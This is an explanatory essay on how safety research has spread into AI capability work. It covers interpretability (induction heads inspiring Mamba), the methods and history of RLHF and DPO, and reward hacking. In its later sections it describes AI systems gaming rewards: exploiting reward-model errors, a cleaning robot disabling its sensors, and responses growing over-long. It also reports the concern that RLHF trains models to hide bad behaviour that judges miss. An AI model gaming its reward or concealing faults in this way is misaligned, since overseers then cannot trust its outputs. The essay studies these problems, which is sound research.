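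Some interpretability work highly influenced 22 of those fifty most-cited outside papers. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that highly influential work acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. That seems reasonable, but 22 out of 50 is not obviously low, and they give no equivalent figure for other subfields. The list also favours older papers, including a 2018 question-answering dataset that predates much of the interpretability research in the study.

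### What researchers say about it

The survey responses are more favourable than the citation labels. The median respondent from outside the field used interpretability concepts "sometimes" in daily work. Of these respondents, 60% said that the field gave them research ideas, and 65% said that it changed their picture of what models can and cannot do, a kind of influence that citations rarely capture. Only nine of all 138 respondents said that the field had no effect on their work. However, people who care about interpretability were probably more likely to answer the survey, as Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge.

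Respondents also rated how important interpretability was to several kinds of work. Of them, 72% called it "very important" for bias and 63% for reasoning. No area was rated lower than engineering large language models, which is the closest of these to what capability researchers do at AI companies. For that work, 31% said interpretability was not important and 47% said it was somewhat important, which leaves about 22% for "very important".

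Most respondents agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly since 2019 without interpretability findings, but not that progress would have been impossible. Oddly, people who worked on interpretability, people who read more about it than about other topics, and people who often used its concepts gave it less credit than other respondents did.

Mosbach and colleagues offer two main explanations for specialists' lower ratings. Specialists may know the field better and so judge it more accurately. They also see the average interpretability paper, while outsiders mostly see the few famous enough to reach other subfields, so both groups could be right about the papers they have read. The groups may also differ in research experience or in what they mean by "progress", which the survey deliberately left undefined. Still, self-interest would probably raise specialists' ratings, so their lower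 ratings deserve some weight.

A quarter of the people who answered the survey question about what the field lacked mentioned a big picture or unified understanding. The next most common complaints were that the work was not useful in practice, did not improve models and did not lead to actions. Several people who did not find interpretability useful in their own work believed that a good model needed only scale and performance. Others objected to the premise of the study because they valued understanding models for its own sake.

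### Two interpretability communities

Two groups study the internals of language models, and only one of them, NLP researchers, is based at ACL and EMNLP. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the two groups split. NLP researchers were publishing analyses of neural language models by 2016. They started a workshop for this work, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and ACL gave it a conference track in 2020.

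Chris Olah, then at OpenAI and working on image models, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from the usual way of explaining an output, which was to highlight the pixels that had affected it most. Members of his group moved to Anthropic and switched to language models in 2021. Their approach had been new in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language it continued work that NLP researchers were already doing. Many of the people who joined the group in this work came from outside NLP, often motivated by the belief that advanced AI threatened human survival and that understanding models might reduce the danger.

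The word "mechanistic" has since become confusing. In its strictest sense, it means explaining a model's output through causes inside the network. People also use it for any study of a model's internals, for anything the newer community produces, and even for interpretability as a whole. Saphra and Wiegreffe think many NLP researchers adopted the label to join a conversation that had attracted students and grant money.

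The complaints about missing citations come mostly from the older community and are directed at the newer one. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one 2023 paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Others said that mechanistic researchers were reinventing existing tools. Activation patching, for example, copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which parts affect the output. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited it to a 2022 paper, although two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Many guides for newcomers begin with literature from 2021 or 2022, so their readers could easily miss earlier work.

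NLP researchers overlooked mechanistic work too, but often because they did not know it existed. Until mid-2023 most of it appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the AI alignment community argued against publishing it because they feared it would help others build more dangerous systems.

Saphra and Wiegreffe support their account with examples and social media posts, not citation counts, and both have published in the older tradition. The history is well documented, but it is still an open question how often each side fails to cite the other. A citation graph could answer it. Other machine-learning researchers had also overlooked NLP work before. An earlier analysis by Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any of the ACL conferences.

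Because of this split, the citation results mainly describe the older community's work. Mechanistic researchers preferred machine-learning conferences and their own workshops, which Mosbach and colleagues did not use as starting points. The survey partly makes up for this, since people could name any paper that had influenced them. Five of the 29 papers named more than once (about 17%) dealt with mechanistic interpretability.

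### From induction heads to new architectures

One of the clearest cases of capability researchers using safety-motivated interpretability involves mechanistic work. Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). They contain many attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens when the model predicts the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of heads that work together to copy patterns. One head adds a record of the previous token to each token. The other, called the induction head, uses these records to find what followed the current token last time and makes the model more likely to produce it again. If a text has mentioned "Marta Quill" and "Marta" appears again, the induction head raises the probability of "Quill".

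Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety as their motive, reasoning that people who know why a model produces its outputs may be able to fix present problems and anticipate later ones. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined broadly as a model's predictions improving as it gets further into a text. In 34 transformers they followed through training, the heads formed just as in-context learning suddenly improved. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had mainly correlations, and they described the overall case as preliminary and indirect.

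Olsson and colleagues' paper went online in March 2022, and by December capability researchers had used it to design a new kind of model. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs rises steeply as texts get longer. State space models need less computation because they compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, but at the time they were worse at predicting language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two toy tasks to investigate why, and cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to solve such tasks explains most in-context learning.

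In the induction-head task, a special token appears among random ones and then again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads a list of pairs, such as letters and numbers, and must give the number paired with a particular letter. Existing state space models did badly on these tasks, so Fu and colleagues built a layer called H3 to make up for this. One part of the layer tracks the most recent tokens, another stores a token for the rest of the text, and multiplying signals together lets the model compare tokens. To learn that "a" goes with 3, for instance, the layer stores the 3 because the token before it was "a", and outputs it when "a" appears again. This closely resembles how an induction head works, though Fu and colleagues took the layer's general form from linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention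 that needs less computation.

| Model | Induction-head task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so H3 closed most of the gap on real language as well as on the toy tasks. Its advantage over Gated State Spaces mostly disappeared when Fu and colleagues put two ordinary attention layers into each model, with H3 scoring 19.6 and Gated State Spaces 19.8.

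Tri Dao, a lead author on that paper, also co-wrote a better-known successor, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023). Gu and Dao point out that earlier state space models update their memory by the same rule for every token, so they can't keep the important tokens and drop the rest. In Mamba the rule depends on the current token. They report that their model with about three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. They write that the design builds on intuition from two toy tasks, selective copying and induction heads, and cite Olsson and colleagues for induction heads.

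Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, state that induction heads directly influenced Mamba's design. The Mamba paper supports the somewhat weaker claim that research on induction heads helped Gu and Dao see what state space models lacked and gave them a way to test for it. But selective copying adapts a much older task, and Gu and Dao also connect their mechanism to the gates in older recurrent networks and mention earlier attempts at special cases of it. They might have reached the same design without interpretability research, though they cite it as more than background.

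Someone designing an architecture only needed to know that transformers could do the toy tasks, that rival architectures couldn't, and that a model that learned to do them also got better at ordinary text. Neither design depended on induction heads being the main source of in-context learning in large models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how directly the heads are involved.

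The tasks have since become routine tests for new architectures. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) uses the induction-head task and cites a source for the term, and *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) includes a long-range version of the task. Credit for associative recall is less consistent. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) credits Olsson and colleagues with introducing it, but Fu and colleagues had cited a different source. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) tests recall of several pairs at once and attributes that test to a later paper on efficient language models. Counting citations of the induction-heads paper would therefore include some credit that belongs to other papers and could miss researchers who know the tests only from capability papers.

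Interpretability research has also affected the choice of training data. *AttentionInfluence* (2025) builds on another group's discovery of retrieval heads, which are attention heads that fetch relevant information from earlier in a text. It finds these heads in a model with a similar test, then uses them to select training text. It also cites Olsson and colleagues, but only as background.

H3 and Mamba were attempts to make language models use less compute and perform better, and their use of induction heads did not make models safer. People who argued against publishing mechanistic interpretability research worried about this kind of use.

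### Whether developers use interpretability

These examples come from published research. There is less evidence about what AI developers do when they build models, and the main recent assessment comes from interpretability researchers themselves. Orgad and colleagues, including Mosbach, Saphra and Wiegreffe, write that concern is mounting that much of the field has had no practical impact. They say that alignment today relies on fine-tuning and data curation rather than on an understanding of the model's internals.

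They propose judging interpretability work by whether it leads people to do things outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have done. This is a much stricter test than citation. It is also harder to apply, because it requires knowing what a developer would have done without the research. Mamba would count as an example only if Gu and Dao would have built something different without it.

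Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives. Reviewers accept papers that present new methods without asking for an application, and may dismiss an application as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer flag them as insufficiently actionable.

Competition from simpler methods is probably a bigger obstacle. Developers can often change a model's behaviour by rewriting the prompt or training it a little more, and neither requires knowing how the model works internally. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. They concede that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence that interpretability outperforms the alternatives with little extra effort. Developers who ignore this research may have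 read it and made a reasonable choice.

They also give examples of success, which they say are a small fraction of the literature. One robotics project estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed the robot's performance, and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Representation fine-tuning, a way of adapting a model by adjusting its internal representations, drew on interpretability findings. Anthropic analysed Claude's internal activations during a safety audit, so at least one leading developer uses such methods for testing.

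Orgad and colleagues take a more negative view of citations than Mosbach and colleagues, whose earlier study they cite. Orgad and colleagues say it shows that most citations of interpretability papers do not credit changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Mosbach and colleagues found that background citations were the most common kind for leading papers, but they did not measure how many citations credited such changes, and they emphasised the new methods that had come out of interpretability work.

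Orgad and colleagues also list access as a barrier. Most interpretability methods require a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and companies often keep these private. This limits outsiders, but a company can examine its own models and need not publish what it learns. Public papers may therefore understate how much the leading companies use interpretability.

Some interpretability researchers now build applications themselves. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) uses interpretability techniques to add new tokens to a model's vocabulary, and presents this as part of the actionable interpretability that Orgad and colleagues call for. It lists related work on estimating a model's confidence, steering its outputs and detecting harmful behaviour. If more researchers work this way, uptake will be harder to measure by counting citations from one group to another,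 because the same people will make the discoveries and use them.

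## Learning from human preferences

Capability researchers adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a working method, whereas they cite interpretability mostly as background. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of RLHF partly because they worried that AI systems would pursue goals nobody intended. Lambert (2025), a researcher who has trained many open models, writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that since late 2023 developers have needed some kind of preference training to release a good language model.

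Learning from human preferences is probably the clearest case of safety research becoming standard practice. But the core idea is older than the safety field's interest in it, and people who worry about AI risk disagree about whether the method's success helped.

### How the method works

RLHF suits goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula, such as a good summary. Most readers can say which of two summaries is better. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text. Before RLHF, they usually train it on example answers written by people, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

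The developer then has the model write several responses to the same prompt and pays people to choose between them, which is easier than scoring each one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale, and that comparisons were almost as useful for training.

The next step is to train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is:

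P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, so the predicted probability is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability because only the difference matters, much as it does in chess ratings.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. If the person chose A, the model was roughly right, and its scores move a little further apart. If the person chose B, the scores move closer together, and the adjustment is nearly three times as strong. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score responses that nobody has read.

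In the last step, the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes responses to new prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, for years usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a restraint, the policy can drift into strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

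R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.2 and a response scores 2.0, but the policy is twenty times as likely to write it as the original model was. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the net score is 1.4. A response that scores 1.6 and is no more likely than before has no penalty, so it ranks higher. The average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

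### Older research on learning from preferences

The usual reference for RLHF is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. They present their work as continuing a long line of research on learning from human ratings and rankings. In one early system, TAMER (2009), people scored a program's actions and the program learned to predict the scores.

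The closest predecessors date from 2012 and 2014. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of asking for preferences closely follows Wilson and colleagues. Akrour's group had worked on small problems where the reward depended on hand-coded features, and had asked people to compare whole runs of a task. Wilson's group had tested its method on simulated human feedback. Christiano and colleagues claimed scale as their own contribution. They used deep neural networks and clips of one or two seconds, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human effort.

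The reward model also draws on search engine research. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) traces its approach to research on learning to rank, which had used explicit ratings and users' clicks to order search results.

The idea of fitting a reward to human preferences and then optimising it came from outside safety research. Safety researchers made it work with deep learning, and a few years later with large language models.

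### From video games to ChatGPT

Christiano and colleagues taught programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the true score. Contractors watched pairs of clips and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of the raters' time, and the raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good reward formula.

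Safety is part of the paper's stated motivation. Its introduction gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, and points out that a hand-written reward will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what the person wants. It connects this to worries about misaligned AI, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* among others. A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out a research programme on alignment based on learned rewards.

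Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI brought the method to language models in 2019, using GPT-2. They took the human comparisons from Christiano and colleagues, and the penalty for drifting from the original model from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had worked on generating music and dialogue. GPT-2 learned to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style from 5,000 comparisons, but summarising went less well. With 60,000 comparisons, the models became what the team called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article. People still preferred the article's first three sentences to the models' summaries. The paper's abstract mentions making reinforcement learning "practical and safe", while the introduction gives a more ordinary motive, which is that many language tasks lack good training data or scoring formulas.

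Stiennon and colleagues kept nearly all of this and improved the data. The earlier labellers had often disagreed with the researchers about what made a summary good, so the team trained its own labellers closely, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored agreement. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In one paragraph of the introduction, they say the long-term reason for the work is that more powerful systems will make mistakes that are harder to spot and more dangerous.

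In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same procedure to almost anything customers asked GPT-3 to do, and called the resulting model InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's responses to 33,000. They ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields six to 36 pairwise comparisons. The team also mixed in some of the original text-prediction training, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

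OpenAI's alignment team wrote the InstructGPT paper, which discusses alignment throughout and describes RLHF as a building block for several proposals to align superhuman systems. But the team also writes that during training it prioritized helpfulness when a user asked for something harmful. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

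Christiano is an author of all four papers, from the Atari work to InstructGPT. Semantic Scholar's "highly influential" label excludes papers with a shared author, so it covers none of the citations between these four.

### Direct preference optimisation and later recipes

PPO is expensive and fiddly, since the developer has to run several models at once. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. The trick is mathematical. For the penalised reward above, the best possible policy multiplies the original model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning this around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

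r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The 1952 Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels. A developer can therefore put the language model's probabilities into the formula and train on the comparisons directly. The model learns to favour the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the original model did. DPO drops the reinforcement learning but keeps the human comparisons, the formula and the anchor to the original model.

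Lambert recounts that DPO had little visible effect for some months after its release in May 2023. Then several teams found that it needed a lower learning rate, and two open models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, made it popular. (Lambert worked on both, so he is describing his own side's success.)

Preference training has since become one stage among several. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. This technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is now the main way to train models to reason. DeepSeek relied on it heavily for R1 and added preference reward models in a final round, alongside more checkable problems. In 2026 several developers, including Xiaomi and Nvidia, trained specialist models separately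 and then taught a single model to imitate them.

Recent papers tend to present RLHF as ordinary machine learning. *RENEW* (2026) uses human preferences to correct a program's internal simulation of its environment instead of its goals. It cites Christiano and colleagues for the method, and its summary of RLHF doesn't mention safety. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) credits Christiano's and Ziegler's groups, but argues that a single score can't represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to a new language, does mention that RLHF shows promise in reducing toxic or harmful output. It credits Ouyang and colleagues with having "formally outlined" the algorithm, although Stiennon and colleagues had already described the same stages.

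Credit for RLHF is spread over at least four papers. The InstructGPT paper has about 13,000 citations, and many of the people who cite it may never have looked at the 2017 paper.

### Constitutional AI

In 2022, Anthropic introduced a variant called Constitutional AI, which replaces many of the human judgments with a model's own, guided by a written list of principles. The model first criticises and revises its answers using these principles. Later, a model compares pairs of responses, and its choices train the reward model. Anthropic wanted a harmless assistant without paying people to label large amounts of harmful text.

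*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) uses a simple prompt for the judging step. The prompt gives a model a conversation and two possible responses, and tells it to pick the one that better fits a stated principle, "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives".

Many developers besides Anthropic now train on AI judgments. In Lambert's view, UltraFeedback, a dataset of ratings by GPT-4, was still arguably the best available for open preference training a year after Zephyr-Beta. The written constitution seems to have been adopted less widely than the idea of letting a model do the labelling. Cost would have pushed developers towards AI labelling anyway, since human preference data can cost between $100,000 and $1 million.

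### The dispute over what RLHF achieved

Christiano defended his RLHF research in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people evaluate what it does and train it on their evaluations. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to considered this impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. Building a basic version made it possible to study those problems. It also supplied parts for more ambitious schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

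He also argued that RLHF mattered little to commercial progress at the time. He thought that training on good example dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and far better than the public expected. He later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by perhaps a few days.

His critics found this hard to believe. They saw RLHF as the main difference between GPT-3, which had impressed developers, and ChatGPT, which set off a race between Google and Microsoft. One critic estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano thought that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while this critic estimated eight to sixteen. These are guesses, but they suggest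 the two sides disagreed less than their rhetoric implied.

Several published experiments compare models with and without RLHF. In each row of this table, people chose between outputs of the two models.

| Model with RLHF | Compared with | Preference for the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, cheerful story continuations | The same model before RLHF | 88% |
| InstructGPT (175 billion parameters) | GPT-3 of the same size | 85% |
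| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 fine-tuned on contractors' example answers | 73% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a public instruction dataset | 78% |

The fourth comparison is the most relevant to Christiano's claim, because both models had learned from example answers and only one had gone through RLHF. A 73% preference for the RLHF model is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well". Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 85% preference corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 points and a 73% preference to about 1.0. This suggests that, roughly, RLHF accounts for a bit more than half of the improvement over plain GPT-3 and the example answers account for the rest.

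However, the RLHF model was trained on the rankings as well as the example answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would have done if OpenAI had spent the same money on more examples. The labellers who judged the results also came from the group that had produced the training data, but a separate set of labellers had similar preferences.

The summarisation results are similar. People preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For a larger pair of models, Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and supervised training, because the RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries.

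Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. Training InstructGPT with RLHF took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed. An InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters also answered customers' prompts better than GPT-3 with 175 billion. Christiano was a co-author, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have seen the commercial value of this work in 2022.

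None of this establishes that RLHF made ChatGPT a success. OpenAI has not published a comparison between ChatGPT and the same model trained only on example dialogues, and ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model than the original GPT-3. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and judged the difference between them real but modest. Only the second had gone through PPO, but their training data may also have differed. A critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users in early 2023. An outside observer guessed that it had not gone through RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft might have trained it badly, and that web search gave users extra ways to provoke it.

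Average preference scores don't show how bad a model's worst answers are, which matters a great deal to a company releasing a chatbot to millions of people. If RLHF mainly prevents embarrassing failures, it could decide whether a product is fit to release even if it improves average quality only modestly. The published comparisons don't settle this, because the worst kinds of output were too rare on customers' prompts for Ouyang and colleagues to find significant differences.

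The safety gains in the InstructGPT paper were mixed. On tasks that called for answers using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it was no better without that instruction and much worse when told to be toxic. It also did no better on tests for social bias. RLHF made the model better at doing what people asked, which improves safety only when the request is harmless. Later developers also used preference training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, as Anthropic did with early versions of Claude.

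Some critics also object that RLHF hides problems by training models to avoid whatever looks bad to a human judge. Bad behaviour that looks fine would survive, and developers might feel safer than they should. Christiano accepted that this can happen, but replied that researchers can still get realistic failures to study by training models without RLHF or with deliberately weak judges.

### Whether others would have developed it

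Developers have undoubtedly adopted RLHF, but much of the dispute depends on whether they would have had it without safety researchers.

Other researchers were developing similar methods. In 2019, the same year as Ziegler and colleagues' paper, Böhm and colleagues independently learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and trained a summariser against it. Other groups had used human feedback as a reward for translation and dialogue. The newer technique of training on checkable answers has an even weaker link to safety research, because language researchers had been using reinforcement learning with automatically computed scores since at least 2015. Lambert argues that this technique still builds extensively on the ideas and infrastructure of RLHF. If he is right, RLHF has also contributed to advances in capability beyond chatbots.

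But unlike OpenAI's team, none of these groups spent years scaling the method to the largest models available. The method spread partly because its developers changed jobs. Critics noted that before ChatGPT, the only other lab they knew of with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. DeepMind did train two systems with RLHF in 2022, GopherCite and Sparrow, but by then Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first language-model work on the method, had moved there.

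Lambert's history of 2023 also counts against the idea that RLHF was bound to arrive when it did. Even after OpenAI had publicly credited RLHF for ChatGPT, many companies doubted that they needed it, and the phrase "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was popular. Without ChatGPT's example, they might have taken considerably longer to adopt it. But their doubts also suggest that they were already fairly happy with the models they got from supervised training, which was Christiano's point.

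Someone would probably have applied preference learning to large language models eventually, and safety researchers probably made it happen sooner, though it is unclear by how much. One critic argued that if RLHF was coming anyway, Christiano's work did little for either safety or the AI race, and if it wasn't, he bears more responsibility for the race. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner. In that case, an earlier start would have sped up both the commercial use of RLHF and the study of its failures, and the disagreement is over which mattered more.

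## Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. RLHF is prone to it because the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Safety researchers included the problem in a research agenda in 2016, and the Chinese company DeepSeek now gives it as a reason for how it trains reasoning models. This makes reward hacking a good test of whether engineers have absorbed an idea from safety research so thoroughly that they use it without citing a source.

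### The 2016 agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems that could lead to accidents with AI systems, and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision (reward hacking). It should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, although nobody has time to check every decision (scalable oversight). It needs to try out ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

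Amodei and colleagues present reward hacking as a problem others had already observed. They mention a genetic algorithm that was supposed to produce a timekeeping circuit and instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC. They also cite Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim for it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that cases of reward hacking have general causes and should be studied together, rather than treated as individual designers' mistakes. A cleaning robot can judge whether an office is clean only by what its sensors detect. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, because bleach use normally goes with cleaning, it may pour bleach down the drain. And if a neural network computes the reward, some unusual inputs may get absurdly high scores. That last cause applies directly to the reward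 models that RLHF later made common.

They also suggested ten preliminary remedies. For instance, designers could cap the reward, or combine several rewards in the hope that no single trick would work on all of them. They could also set trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone, and stop the system if it exploits one.

### Citations of the agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had 3,661 citations on Google Scholar, according to an undated review of the same name on a personal website. A more recent informal estimate is about 5,000. Both figures are high for a paper that reports no experiments.

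It's harder to tell what the citations are for. In a hand-picked sample of four citing papers, three cite the agenda only as background. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a "landmark paper" and lists its five problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises the same list and retells the cleaning robot example. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) includes it in a string of seven references on reward hacking.

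*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) builds on a proposal by Amodei and colleagues to test whether a program could reach a simple goal in a toy world without breaking things it had not been told to protect. It provides a set of toy worlds, including one that tests whether a program can get from one place to another without changing its surroundings irreversibly. Standard learning algorithms did well on the observable reward but failed the tests of what the designers wanted. This was unsurprising, because nothing in the algorithms dealt with that problem.

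Even this paper credits the agenda for only one of the four problems they clearly share, avoiding side effects. For distributional shift and safe exploration, it cites older work from outside the agenda. For reward hacking, which it calls "reward gaming", it cites a different 2016 piece, by Clark and Amodei. An agenda that collects existing problems can easily lose credit because a careful author will cite the original work on each one. The changing names also make uptake harder to trace, since a search for "reward hacking" would miss papers that say "reward gaming" or "specification gaming".

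All four papers are about safety or reliability, so they reveal little about how capability researchers used the agenda. People who built tools for the whole field showed some early interest. According to OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a note that accompanied the paper, some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, a collection of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. But *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports that Gym had only a few safety tasks, all based on balancing a pole on a cart.

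### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave engineers a way to measure reward hacking. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they studied how the real quality of a language model's responses changes as the model learns to score higher on an imperfect reward model.

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these comparisons. They optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

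They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases they measured how far the results had moved from the original model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R then followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

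The original model's average score is set to zero. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α determines how fast quality improves at the start, and β determines how soon further optimisation does harm.

Best-of-n is easier to work through because its KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, depends only on n. For n = 1,000 the divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, and its square root is d = 2.43. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or about 0.95. The same calculation for other values of n gives this table.

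| Responses to choose from (n) | Distance from the original model (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, quality peaks at about 148 responses. Picking the response with the highest proxy score from 60,000 gives a worse result than picking it from ten, and takes 6,000 times as much compute.

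Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. The formula still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, which is much better evidence for it than a fit to data they already had.

They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the proxy learns to reward length, and the language model then produces longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. They had seen this in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up.

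Several of the results are useful to anyone who trains models, whatever they think about AI risk. Proxies held up better under optimisation when they were larger or trained on more data, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model. It worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also calculated that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback should help, under some simplifying assumptions.

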